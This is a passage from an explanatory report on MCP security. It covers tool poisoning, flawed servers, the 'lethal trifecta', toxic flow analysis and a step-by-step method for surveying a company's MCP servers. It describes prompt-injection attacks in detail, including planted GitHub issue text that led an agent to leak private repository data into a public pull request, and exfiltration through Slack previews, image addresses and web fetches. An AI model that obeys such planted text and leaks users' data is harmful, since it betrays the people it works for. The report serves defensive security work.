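Names provide little protection on npm, where developers freely add "mcp" or "server" to a product's name. Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such additions, and in about 81% of the groups the packages came from different developers. Most of these developers are probably honest and connected the same product independently. But a user can't tell from the name which package, if any, comes from the company that makes the product.

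Malicious servers seem to have been rare when researchers looked for them. Li and Gao extracted 44,499 tools from Python servers and found 14 with malicious descriptions, most of which appeared to be demonstrations. However, they searched only Python servers and mainly looked for a marker used in known attacks. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of them and ordinary security flaws in 7.2%. The two studies used different methods and counted different things, so the true rate is uncertain. A company that runs its own marketplace can at least approve each version before employees receive it.

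### Faults in honest servers

Cyata found three flaws in Anthropic's Git server that an attacker could exploit through planted text, without contacting the server. An agent that had read a malicious README could use two of them to run the server's tools on folders they were not meant to access.

The last flaw was in how the server passed arguments to Git's command line. Git treats some arguments as options that change what a command does, and some options write to files. Because the server didn't check the arguments, text meant to name something in the project could change the command instead. An agent's model can supply these arguments after reading a stranger's README, so the flaw is more serious than programmers might think if they expect arguments only from the user. The remedy is for the server's code to check every folder and argument it receives.

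A company that pins its servers to an approved version avoids a hostile update like the one to `postmark-mcp`, but it also misses later repairs like Anthropic's. Pinning therefore only works if someone reviews new releases promptly.

The original developers of some flawed servers will never fix them. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a flaw in a Slack server that Anthropic released and no longer maintains. When someone posts a link, Slack can fetch the page to show a preview. An agent steered by planted text could post a link with private data in the address, and Slack's preview request would send that data to an outside server. This could happen even if the agent was only allowed to post in a private channel.

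Attackers can exploit other flaws without the agent making a mistake. WhatsApp MCP Server ran a service on the user's computer that could send messages and files, and the service accepted requests without a login. Another program on the same computer could have used it to take files. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10 for severity. The developers fixed it in version 0.2.1.

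Li and Gao describe how a host starts each local server by running a command stored in the host's settings. Anyone who can change those settings can run a program with the user's permissions. In April 2026 the security company OX Security called this a systemic flaw in MCP. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected. Shaikh and Montaruli credit OX with identifying 14 vulnerabilities in MCP software, including some that let an attacker run code through these startup commands.

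Anthropic has a point, because the setting exists to start programs. The danger comes from applications that let other people fill in the setting, for example through a web form, or that let an agent edit its own settings after reading untrusted text. But many developers build on the same MCP software kits, and some will overlook this danger. A safer default in the kits, such as a list of permitted commands, would protect their applications.

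### Who has to fix them

Shaikh and Montaruli reported five weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of an MCP software kit replied that hosts should protect users from changed descriptions by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, which makes the most widely downloaded framework in the study, replied that its library should pass on exactly what the server provides and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft pointed out that the attacker must already control an MCP server, and that its documentation describes such servers as trusted. The company deepset took a similar view but agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

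The vendors' argument is strong for local servers. A malicious program on the user's computer can usually read the user's files directly, so it has little need to trick a model into doing it. The argument is much weaker for remote servers, which can't access the computer directly. A remote server's description can give its author a way to reach the user's files and mail through the agent, even if the user trusted the server only to report the weather.

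Reviewing tool calls is also a weaker safeguard than the kit's maintainers suggest. In both of Invariant Labs' demonstrations, the dialog left out the important part of the call. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding agent, show all the arguments, but users have to scroll sideways to read long ones. They add that people who approve many calls get into the habit of clicking without reading.

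Frameworks can reasonably leave out checks for malicious descriptions, since the scanner missed more than half of the scenarios and flagged some legitimate tools. Failing to report changes is harder to justify, because comparing two hashes requires no judgement about content. A framework that did this would protect every application built on it, though each application would still need to show the change to someone who can assess it.

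### Effects of the July 2026 revision

The July revision of the protocol removed sessions, which attackers could target. Under earlier versions, a remote server could give a client a session identifier. Anyone who stole the identifier could send messages as that client if the server checked nothing else.

Some of the risk has moved into the model's context, which now holds the identifiers that link one call to the next, such as a shopping basket number. Malicious instructions planted in that context could get the agent to send an identifier to another server or replace it with one the attacker chose. If the shop's server accepts a valid basket number from anyone, an attacker can use a stolen number much as they would have used a stolen session. The server should check on every call that the basket belongs to the user whose access token came with the request.

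The revision also lets servers suggest how long a client may reuse a list of tools. A client that follows a five-minute suggestion may fetch a changed description mid-conversation. If the server's author withdraws a bad description, the client may keep it until the five minutes are up. Tool poisoning still works as it did before July.

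## How separate tools combine into a path to harm

An agent can leak a company's files even if the company has rejected every malicious server and fixed every flawed one. Suppose an agent has one tool for opening web pages, one for reading files on the user's computer and one for sending email. The web tool can't read files, the file tool can't reach the internet, and the email tool sends only what the agent gives it, so a reviewer who examines each tool separately will find little to object to. But an instruction on a web page can lead the agent to read a file and email it to a stranger. None of the tools could do this alone, but the agent connects them by passing text from one tool's result into the next tool call.

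### Three roles in data theft

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs a way to feed it malicious instructions, a tool that reads private data, and a way to send that data out. Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) gave this combination its usual name. Willison argues that MCP makes the trifecta likely because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A company that builds a whole assistant can usually stop a reported attack by blocking that last step, and most of the vendors in Willison's list of past cases did so promptly. But when a user connects one vendor's mail server and another vendor's web server to the same agent, neither vendor knows about the combination.

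A single tool can fill more than one role. A tool that reads a mailbox gives the agent both text from strangers and private correspondence, so the path to harm requires only a way to send data out.

An attack can work even if the agent reads the private data before the attacker's text. If the agent has already read a salary spreadsheet when it opens a stranger's ticket, the spreadsheet is in its context, and the text planted in the ticket only has to get the agent to send it. A rule that stops agents from reading private files after they read untrusted text would not prevent this.

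### Damage without an exit

An attacker who wants to change or run something needs only an entry point and a tool that does it. Invariant Labs' scanner documentation has separate warnings for data leaks and for these destructive paths. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), which tests MCP servers for common developer mistakes, also scores the two harms separately. It counts a breach of confidentiality when private material reaches a place the attacker controls, and a breach of integrity when the agent takes a high-impact action without passing the required checks and the attacker chose the action's target or details, such as the recipient of a payment.

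In LayerX's destructive calendar attack on Claude Desktop, one extension read the event and another ran the code. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a less direct path. An outsider posts in a shared chat channel, and the user's agent reads the post and edits a file that the computer runs whenever the user opens a new terminal window. The attacker's program then starts each time, even long after the conversation with the agent has ended.

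Blocking outgoing mail does not stop these attacks. A tool that runs commands can also send stolen data out when no other tool can, because most computers have a command for sending a file to a web address.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program led into using its legitimate authority for someone else. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from the computing company Tymshare. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) dates the story to 1977. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run. The operators gave it permission to write to a protected directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but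 the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

The operating system had checked that the compiler had permission to write in that directory. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. His remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

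An agent that works with the user's token has the same problem. When it calls a tool, the service checks whether the user may read the file or post the comment. The user has permission, so the call goes through even if a stranger's text prompted it. A stricter login doesn't help, because the token really does belong to the user.

Capabilities solve only part of the problem for agents. The compiler's programmers knew which file name came from the user, so they could have kept the two authorities apart. But nobody can reliably tell which sentence in a model's context led it to make a particular tool call. Whoever starts the task therefore has to limit the agent's authority beforehand, for example by giving it access to one project instead of all projects.

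### The GitHub case

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) demonstrated a data theft in which one non-malicious server filled all three roles. On GitHub, people propose changes to a repository's code through pull requests.

The researchers set up a user with a public repository containing a Pac-Man game and several private repositories with personal information. They planted instructions in an issue in the public repository, as any outsider could have done. The user had connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server, and asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched material from the private repositories and put it in a pull request in the public repository. Anyone could then read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

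The MCP server's code worked as intended. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server gave the agent access to private information because it worked on the user's account. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) also attributes the leak to the blanket access that users grant this server. But it says that the access enabled "malicious or compromised tools" to leak private content, which is misleading because the tools in Invariant's demonstration were neither malicious nor compromised.

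Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let an agent run without approvals. Invariant gives no success rate for its attack, and the model is from 2025, so the case is better evidence that the path existed than of how often an agent would follow it today.

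Changes outside the GitHub MCP server's code could have stopped the attack at almost any step, though each has a drawback or gives only partial protection. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* said in its headline that there was "no obvious fix", which is fair if it means a fix to the server's code.

| Step | Fix that would have broken it | Cost or remaining gap |
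|---|---|---|
| An outsider posts an issue | Only known contributors can open issues | The public can't report bugs |
| The agent reads the issue | The server returns only the issue's number, status and date | The agent can't summarise the problem |
| The model obeys the planted text | Training or a detector | Neither is reliable; many ready-made detectors missed this attack, according to Invariant |
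| The agent reads private repositories | A token for the public repository only, or a limit of one repository per session | Other servers may still supply private data |
| The agent opens a public pull request | A read-only token, or a user who checks every change | Exits outside GitHub remain, and users may approve without reading |
| The outsider reads the pull request | None; monitoring could only reveal the leak | The data is already public |

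The narrow token fits this task best because the user asked only about issues in the public repository. Invariant proposes the one-repository limit as a more flexible alternative and sells software that enforces it. Its sample rule compares the repository names in successive calls, so it could not check calls to a search tool that takes no repository name.

### Path analysis

An analyst can look for such paths before an attack by drawing the tools as a graph. Each tool is a node, and an edge runs from one tool to another if the first tool's output could influence a call to the second. The analyst labels each tool with its roles, such as reading untrusted text, reading private data or sending data out, and flags every route that combines these three. The analyst also flags, as a separate warning, every route from untrusted text to a tool that changes or runs something.

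Identity checks can't find these routes, because each call along them is legitimate. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) relates protection from confused deputies to information-flow integrity, the property that untrusted data doesn't influence what a program does to protected resources. Path analysis applies the same idea loosely. It traces the data and marks where untrusted data could have such an influence, without proving that it will.

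Invariant Labs (2025) published a method called toxic flow analysis in July. It builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, labels the graph for trust, sensitivity and possible exits for data, and then scores the dangerous sequences. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), published just after Snyk bought Invariant, adds that the method can combine an agent's settings with records of what it does when running.

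Invariant points out that an agent may use any combination of its tools, and 20 tools have over a million possible combinations. The graph makes it unnecessary to list them. An ordinary host puts every result into one context, so every tool has an edge to every other. If $e$ tools are entry points, $p$ read private data and $x$ are exits, the number of routes is

$$R = e \times p \times x$$

An agent with 4 entry points, 5 tools that read private data and 3 exits has 60 routes that combine one of each. Removing one exit eliminates 20 routes, while removing one entry point eliminates 15. Removing all three exits eliminates all 60, so a few changes may be enough to resolve 60 warnings.

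Labelling each tool correctly is harder than checking how the tools combine. *Agent Scan*, the current form of Invariant's scanner, finds the MCP servers in an agent's settings, connects to them and retrieves their tool descriptions. A description covers what a tool does, but usually not who can write the text it returns. For example, "Get an error report" omits that any visitor to the website can send one. Scanning also carries a small risk, because connecting to a local server means running the command in the settings, so the scanner prompts for approval first.

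Other researchers examine what happens inside a server. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) traces data through the source code, from a tool call to a sensitive operation and from outside content to the tool's output. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) runs the tool in isolation and checks whether material from a file or another source appears in the text the model would receive. A match is firm evidence of a path, but a tool can pass and still leak data in a form the scanner doesn't recognise. Both methods can correct a label that relies on a misleading description, but they can't show which other tools the user has connected.

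In November 2025, the software consultancy Thoughtworks described toxic flow analysis as "still in its early stages". By April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) called it "a primary technique" for finding unsafe data paths, though it still rated the technique "Assess", meaning worth exploring but not yet ready for general adoption. Invariant's announcement includes no figures for missed paths or false warnings.

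### A census of public tools

Zhao and colleagues sorted public MCP tools into the same three roles. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers listed on Pulse MCP, MCP Market and a GitHub list called Awesome MCP Servers, and included only servers that a user can start with a single command.

A language model read each tool's description, the format of its arguments and the server's other tools, then proposed roles for the tool. Three people checked the proposals and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools, or 46%, as potentially risky. The researchers then had Cursor call each of these tools, using marked test data where they could, and checked whether outside text came in, private data appeared or data went out. A model read the logs first, and three people again checked its conclusions.

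| Confirmed role | Tools | Share of all tools |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 4.0% |
| Reads private data | 406 | 3.3% |
| Sends data out | 190 | 1.6% |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 8.7% |

Two tools had all three roles. One of them runs commands, so it can fetch a web page, read a file and upload it.

The 8.7% is best read as a minimum, because the researchers couldn't observe what a tool does if it failed to run. They couldn't register for the outside services that about 30% of the servers needed, and other servers required complicated set-ups or didn't run reliably. Servers for company software were probably affected most, since they usually need an account.

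The labels are also narrow. Only 11 tools counted as both bringing in outside text and reading private data, although any tool that reads mail does both. In one trial, the researchers used two tools that read the user's mail, both from the same Microsoft 365 server, one as the entry point and the other as the source of private data.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the roles combine in practice by building ten chains of three tools and running each chain ten times in Cursor, with approvals switched off. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The chain that never worked ended with a tool that creates a folder in a user's record collection. The researchers suspect that a model is less likely to combine tools with unrelated purposes.

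They also tested seven models, in up to five hosts, on a chain like the one at the start, with a web tool, a file tool and a mail tool. Although the path was the same for every model, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 runs each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. However, the researchers used only three styles of planted text and did not keep rewriting it to make the two resistant models leak data, as a determined attacker would.

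### Exits that don't look like exits

The analysis works only if someone recognises the ways data can leave the system. Willison calls these "almost limitless" and includes links and images among them. If an agent puts a customer's name in the address of a link, the user's click sends the name to whoever runs the site. Putting the name in an image's address can send it without a click, because many hosts load images as soon as the reply appears. The attack on ChatGPT's Mac app used an image in this way.

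| Exit | What sends the data | What decides whether it is open |
|---|---|---|
| A link in the agent's reply | The user's click | Which addresses the host lets the agent link to |
| An image in the agent's reply | The host, when it loads the image | Which sites the host loads images from |
| A document shared outside | The agent, by writing in it or giving an outsider access | The document's sharing settings |
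| A comment on a public ticket | The agent, by posting it | Who can read that ticket |

The host displays links and images in a reply without a tool call, so they do not appear in any list of tools. An analysis that covers only tools would miss that an agent can leak data through links and images. The host therefore needs its own node in the graph, labelled as an exit unless it blocks unknown addresses.

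A commenting tool is an exit on a public ticket but may be harmless on one that only employees can see, so its label depends on the arguments of the call as well as on the tool. When Zhao and colleagues ended a chain with a tool that creates documents in Feishu, an office suite, six of ten runs succeeded. A tool that adds text to Notion pages succeeded in seven. Agents will evidently use such tools to pass on data, but a real attacker gains nothing unless they can open the document.

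A tool that reads web pages can also send data out if it opens any address it receives, because the address itself can contain the data. This is easy to overlook because people think of such tools only as entry points. Willison's running list of trifecta cases includes an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding application, in which the agent leaked credentials by visiting a malicious site. Eight of the ten entry points in Zhao and colleagues' chains fetch web pages. In the chain of web, file and mail tools, the attacker might not have needed the mail tool. The census counted only six tools as both bringing in text and sending it out, so it probably missed many tools that can send data out.

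### When nearly every agent gets a warning

One objection to path analysis is that it flags almost every useful agent. A mail assistant reads strangers' messages, sees private correspondence and sends replies, so path analysis flags it before the user connects any other tool. Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people don't yet appreciate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can do. Willison accepts the restriction and tells users who mix tools to avoid the combination entirely.

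The census suggests how quickly the warnings would spread. Roughly 9.4% of the servers had a confirmed entry point, 11.4% had a tool that reads private data and 7.1% had an exit. If a user picks $k$ servers at random, and the roles are independent, the chance of having all three is about

$$(1-0.906^k)(1-0.886^k)(1-0.929^k)$$

This gives a probability of 5% for five servers, 23% for ten and 60% for twenty. People don't pick servers at random, and the narrow labels make the true figures higher. For an office worker with mail, a calendar, a drive and a chat service, the probability is close to 100%.

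A warning that an agent's tools can combine into a path to harm is useless as an alarm because it applies to every agent. The paths still differ a good deal in risk. An agent that reads a public support form, can look up any customer and can email anyone is at greater risk than one that reads a wiki only employees can edit and shows the user each outgoing message. A score can rank the first agent higher, but someone has to choose its weights, and it shouldn't be treated as a probability of attack.

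The graph is also useful to a company that intends to keep the agent. The mail assistant could stop loading images from unknown sites without anyone noticing. Stopping it from writing to new addresses would be more annoying, and stopping it from reading strangers' mail would defeat its purpose. Rules that forbid certain combinations of capabilities can let the company remove the one it needs least. Willison's advice to avoid the trifecta altogether is safer, but a sales team whose job is to answer strangers' mail will probably not follow it.

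## Internal marketplaces and how to survey one

Drawing an agent's tools as a graph requires a list of those tools. Some companies keep one in an internal marketplace, a catalogue of the MCP servers that employees may connect to their agents. Counts of public servers are a poor substitute, because much of what agents use at work is internal. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, collected input from 46 engineers who build and use MCP servers at work, and reports more use of internal servers than of public ones. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising, since companies mostly want agents to work with their own tickets and documents.

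### What a catalogue contains

A catalogue entry holds what a host needs to start a server or connect to it. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* reproduces an entry from the official public registry for one of SafeDep's own servers. The entry gives a name, a one-line description, a link to the source code, a version number, publication and last-update dates, and the install settings (the package to fetch and its startup arguments). The registry checks little more than the publisher's control of a GitHub account or web domain, so it accepts lookalike names.

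An internal entry needs more. Stacklok's *Shadow MCP*, from a company that sells catalogue software, lists the publisher, the approval status and security signatures. An entry for a ticketing server might look like this invented one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Server | Support tickets |
| Owner | Head of support systems |
| Version | 2.4.1, with a hash of the code and tool descriptions |
| Install settings | Remote, at a company address, with the company's own login |
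| Tools switched on | Search tickets, read a ticket |
| Tools switched off | Comment on a ticket, delete a ticket |
| Who may use it | Support and engineering |
| Approval | 3 September 2026, for this version and these tools |

The entry covers the server thoroughly, but it omits the fact that customers write the tickets.

"Registry", "allow-list" and "gateway" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A public registry lists whatever developers have published, while an internal marketplace lists what one company's employees may use. An allow-list is a rule that a host enforces. According to GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company*, a company can permit all MCP servers, block them all, or restrict its developers to those in a registry it defines. The policy applies to supported code editors and to the command-line version of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant,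 but not to other hosts on the same laptop.

A gateway is a program that forwards calls between hosts and servers, so it can log them, refuse them or hide a tool. Sampath (2026), an engineer at Anthropic, argues in *Gateways are All You Need* that a registry helps people find servers but doesn't give a company logins, permissions, monitoring or credential management. Sampath treats the internal catalogue as one of six parts of a gateway, but a company can also have a catalogue without a gateway. In the simplest case, the catalogue is a wiki page of install commands, and no software checks whether anyone follows it.

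### How companies run theirs

Sierra, which builds AI agents for other companies, published an engineering account of its MCP gateway in July 2026. persistent.info's *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary* (2026), an early draft of that account, describes the work week by week. About one and a half engineers built the gateway. In the first week it connected one service and had a single tool, which returned the user's identity. By July it connected 45 services, and 89% of employees used it each week. Because the gateway was built centrally, Sierra had to handle permissions, auditing and legal review only once.

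In the fourth week the team added a way to block or replace tools it considered dangerous. By the eleventh week, employees were requesting connections to software that the team didn't use and couldn't test, so the team gave each service an owner who knew it. Employees also began adding tools themselves, usually by asking Sierra's internal agent to write the code. In July nearly two-thirds of the code changes came from people other than the two engineers who nominally owned the gateway.

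Sierra's main worry was that an agent might read one customer's confidential procedures and reuse them for another customer. The gateway therefore labels what tools return with the customer it concerns and how sensitive it is. To identify the customer, a program lists the possible ones, a fast model narrows the list and a slower model decides. The gateway then blocks a session that tries to read sensitive data about two customers, unless the user approves this outside the conversation. The labels don't record who wrote a text, so a ticket with planted instructions could be labeled correctly and still reach the agent.

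Uber has more than 10,000 internal services. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, Uber's gateway uses a language model to turn the services' interface definitions into tool descriptions, and each service's owner decides which tools to expose. Every change to the catalogue is a pull request that must pass a security scan. Employees who build an agent can pick single tools from a server and fix some arguments in advance. Fixing arguments could be a strong control, because planted text can't redirect a message if the recipient is fixed.

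Cloudflare's *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026) describes a stricter route, using products that Cloudflare also sells. An employee who wants to expose an internal system first gets approval from an AI governance team, then copies a server template that logs calls and blocks changes by default. Cloudflare hosts these servers remotely, because with local ones each employee decides what to run and when to update it. Akka, another software company, also makes tools read-only by default and grants write access for one tool at a time, with an expiry date.

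Sampath objects to reviewing every server separately because, he says, it overloads security teams and leaves the company with only a handful of usable tools. He proposes that security teams approve a shared platform once and let other teams build on it. He reports that this has expanded MCP use inside and outside Anthropic, but gives no figures. The argument holds for logins and logging, which can work the same way for every server, but not for untrusted text. A ticketing server and an exchange-rate server can run on the same approved platform, but only the ticketing server returns text written by strangers.

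None of these accounts includes a count of entry points. The companies are also describing their own successes, which they measure mainly by how many people use the gateway.

### What approval checks

Approval usually covers the server's author, code and permissions. Reviewers check that the package comes from the company named on it and that someone still maintains it. The NSA recommends that companies give the code their most stringent review. Reviewers also pin the version and check which files, network addresses and accounts the server can use.

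The review can change a tool as well as accept or reject it. A Sierra employee wanted agents to look for common patterns in the "journeys" in customers' agents. The team built a tool in which a separate model first rewords the agent's question to make sure it doesn't ask for sensitive details. The tool then returns a summary, whereas a simpler one would have returned each journey in full.

Approving a server by name alone is not enough. Pluto Security examined `mcp-atlassian`, a server for Jira and Confluence with more than four million downloads. When an employee started it in HTTP mode, it accepted connections from the local network without a login. Combined with two other flaws, this meant a stranger on the same Wi-Fi could run code on the employee's laptop. An allow-list that contains only "mcp-atlassian" permits this mode along with the others. Pluto therefore recommends recording exactly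 which program and version ran, how it started and what it could reach.

All of these checks examine the server, but a ticketing server with a known author, clean code and read-only access still returns whatever customers write in their tickets. The NSA therefore advises companies to treat tool output as untrusted, even from components they have vetted.

Approval also goes out of date. The NSA notes that a server users already trust can often gain new abilities or access to new data without anyone approving the change. A hash will reveal a new version or tool description, but some changes happen outside the server. If an administrator lets anyone put events on employees' calendars, or the internal help desk starts accepting email from outside, the server's code and description stay the same. The approval form needs a question about who can write the content the server returns, and the person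 who runs the calendar or help desk has to answer it.

### Servers outside the catalogue

Employees can install a local server by pasting one command, so many servers never enter a catalogue. Stacklok asked an engineering leader at a large software company how many MCP servers the company ran. The leader said four or five, but a simple script found closer to 30. This is a single anecdote, and Stacklok sells a product that addresses the problem.

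Pluto, a vendor, reports a median of 288 distinct MCP servers per organisation. It doesn't state how many organisations it counted, and companies that hire a firm to look for MCP servers may have more of them than most, so the figure is a poor basis for another company's planning. Pluto's growth figures come from only four customers, whose counts of distinct servers rose by 72% to 98% from May to August 2026. Its median for a single device is only three, which suggests that a company can have a very long list of servers while most of its agents can use only a small part of it.

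Pluto also reports that 82% of installations are of servers that normally bring in text written by someone else. In Zhao and colleagues' census of public servers, only about 9.4% had a confirmed entry point. Both figures can be right, because Pluto counted installations, so a popular mail server counts many times, while the census counted each server once and used narrow labels. Pluto doesn't explain how it sorted the servers, but a higher share among installations is plausible, since people install servers to read mail, search and chat. Pluto also found that 97% of installations send data off the machine, but this figure is less useful because sending data doesn't by itself make a server an exit. A calendar server, for example, sends the date to the calendar company whenever someone asks about a meeting.

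Stacklok argues that developers will use a server they found on GitHub if getting an approved one takes three days and a support ticket. Stacklok has an interest in saying so, but the point is sensible. A slow review process can leave a company with a catalogue of approved servers that few people use.

### Step 1: List every server

A survey should start with the catalogue, the employees' devices and the network, because each shows servers that the others miss.

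| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue or gateway | Approved servers, owners, versions and often usage | Anything employees connected themselves |
| Settings files on devices | Local servers and remote ones that a host on the device uses | Unmanaged devices and hosts the script doesn't know |
| Network traffic | Remote servers that devices contact through the company's network | Local servers that exchange text directly with the host |
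| Scan of the company's own network | Servers that accept connections, including forgotten test servers | Servers hosted elsewhere or switched off during the scan |
| Administrators' pages of chat services | Connections that run from the provider's computers to a remote server | Employees' personal accounts |

Cloudflare looks for unlisted remote servers by searching its employees' web traffic for known server names, addresses that begin with "mcp.", paths such as `/mcp`, and messages that contain MCP methods such as `tools/call`. One pattern matches `initialize`, the opening message that the protocol's July revision removed, so it misses clients that use only the new version. The `tools/call` pattern still works. Pluto points out that the revision also puts method and tool names in the HTTP headers, where monitoring software can find them without reading the rest of the message.

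The NSA recommends scanning the company's network regularly and comparing each scan with the previous one, because servers can move to a different port. These scans find servers that employees have installed and also ones they have published. For example, a developer might wrap an internal system in an MCP server for a few colleagues, move it to a shared machine and put off adding a login.

Comparing the lists is more useful than merging them. A server that appears on 60 laptops but not in the catalogue probably fills a real need, so the company may be better off approving a safe version than blocking it.

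### Step 2: Rank the servers by use

Few companies can examine hundreds of servers at once, so a survey can begin with the servers that the most people and agents call, because planted text has no effect until an agent reads it. Before a red-team exercise against its own staff, Block surveyed the MCP extensions they commonly used and looked for ones that brought in untrusted content, according to *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent*.

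Ranking servers by usage alone would put some dangerous ones too low. For example, a server that only two administrators use may be able to change production systems. Scheduled agents also deserve earlier review because they may read a thousand tickets overnight with nobody watching. Sierra runs such agents under their own accounts, with only the permissions the job needs, which makes the agents easier to find in the logs.

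### Step 3: Record four facts about each tool

For each tool, the surveyor records who can write what it returns, what private data it reads, what it can change and where it can send data. The first, second and fourth facts correspond to the three roles in data theft, and the third covers damage that needs no exit. An invented company's record might begin like this:

| Tool | Who can write what it returns | Private data it reads | What it can change | Where it can send data |
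|---|---|---|---|---|
| List calendar events | Anyone with the user's email address | Meetings and guests | Nothing | Nowhere outside |
| Create a calendar event | No outsider; it returns an event number | None | The calendar | Guests, and anyone who can see the calendar |
| Read a support ticket | Customers | Customers' details | Nothing | Nowhere outside |
| Comment on a ticket | No outsider; it returns a status code | None | The ticket | The customer, if the comment is public |
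| Search the wiki | Employees, and customers they quote | Internal plans | Nothing | Nowhere outside |
| Fetch a web page | Whoever wrote the page | None | Usually nothing | Any site, through the address |
| Get an exchange rate | Nobody; it returns a number | None | Nothing | Nowhere outside |

The record has one line per tool because a server often combines several roles. The calendar server here brings in outsiders' text, reads private data and can send data out. If the company switches off event creation, employees can still ask about their meetings, but the server can no longer send data out.

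Only the second and third columns are easy to fill in from a server's documentation. For the first, the surveyor has to ask whoever runs the calendar or ticketing system which outsiders can write there, and whether any program copies text in from elsewhere. "Customers with an account" is a better answer than "external". The surveyor should note which setting the answer depends on so that someone can recheck it. They should also note whether error messages can contain free text.

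The last column depends on who can read what the tool writes, so the surveyor also has to check the sharing settings of documents and tickets.

### Step 4: Test from an outside account

The people who run a system can be wrong about who can write to it. A harmless test can check the most important answers. With the system owner's permission, a tester uses an account with no connection to the company to send an invitation or open a ticket that contains a random string of letters and no instructions. A colleague then asks an agent an ordinary question, and the tester looks for the string in the tool result that the host or gateway recorded.

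If the string appears, the tool is an entry point. Its absence is weaker evidence, because the agent may have checked the wrong day or the search may not have indexed the file yet. The tester should repeat the query and check the other tools, since a calendar that rejects an invitation may leave the same text in the inbox. Searching again a week later can also show whether a program has copied the string into the chat system or the wiki.

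The test account has to belong to a real outsider. Block's testers first sent calendar invitations from inside the company, so they missed a limit that Google applies only to external invitations. An internal test can also make a system look more open than it is, because Google's known-sender setting lets colleagues' invitations through. A tester's personal address may also count as known.

The test shows only whether text arrives, so it can't replace a controlled attack.

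### Step 5: List what one agent can load

Tools can combine only if text can pass between them, so the surveyor next lists the tools that each kind of agent can load together. A support agent might have tickets, customer records and the wiki, while a developer's agent has the wiki, code and a command line. The surveyor looks for sets that contain an entry point, private data and an exit, and for sets that combine an entry point with a tool that changes something. The list should include every tool a user could switch on, because a user may later add the one that completes such a set.

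Gateways can make these sets look much smaller than they are. Cloudflare's gateway has a mode that replaces the full list of tools with two, one for searching the tools and one for running a short program that calls them. With four internal servers connected, this mode hid 52 tools and reduced the tool definitions from about 9,400 tokens to about 600. A surveyor who asks the gateway for its tools will therefore see only two, although the agent can use 52. Uber is developing a tool that finds and loads other MCP servers on demand. In both designs, the set to record is everything the user has permission to reach.

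Separate agents can also connect through a shared store. If the support agent writes summaries to the wiki and the developer's agent reads them, the surveyor should treat the wiki as a link between the two sets.

### Step 6: Assign an owner and repeat

Each entry needs a person who will notice when it becomes inaccurate. Sierra chose service owners who understood the software behind the connection. Such people are also likely to hear when the support desk opens a new public form, but the MCP server's developer may not. Some entries may therefore need two names, one for the server's code and one for the system whose text the server returns.

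The company should review an entry again whenever it has a new version, a new tool or a changed description. Changes to sharing settings and forwarding rules seldom show up in the catalogue, so the company also has to recheck the busiest entry points at fixed intervals. Sierra's gateway grew from 26 services in its ninth week to 40 four weeks later, so an annual survey would quickly have been out of date.

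### What tool annotations can fill in

Since its March 2025 revision, MCP has let a server attach annotations to a tool, which are hints about how the tool behaves. Four of them can be true or false:

| Annotation | What it means when true | Use in a survey |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | A first guess at what it can change |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | Picks out tools to examine early |
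| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | Little |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, such as the web | A weak clue to entry points and exits |

A surveyor can collect these annotations automatically, and a host can use them to decide when to ask the user for approval. But the server's developer sets them, so they help most with honest servers. The specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

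Even an honest developer can't use MCP's tool annotations to record who writes the text a tool returns. `openWorldHint` comes closest, but a developer might reasonably set it to false for a tool that reads only the user's own calendar, even though outsiders can add text there by sending invitations. The hint also doesn't distinguish text coming in from data going out, so a tool that reads the web and a tool that posts to it get the same value. `readOnlyHint` will be true for many of a company's worst entry points, because they only read outsiders' text.

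### What scanners can fill in

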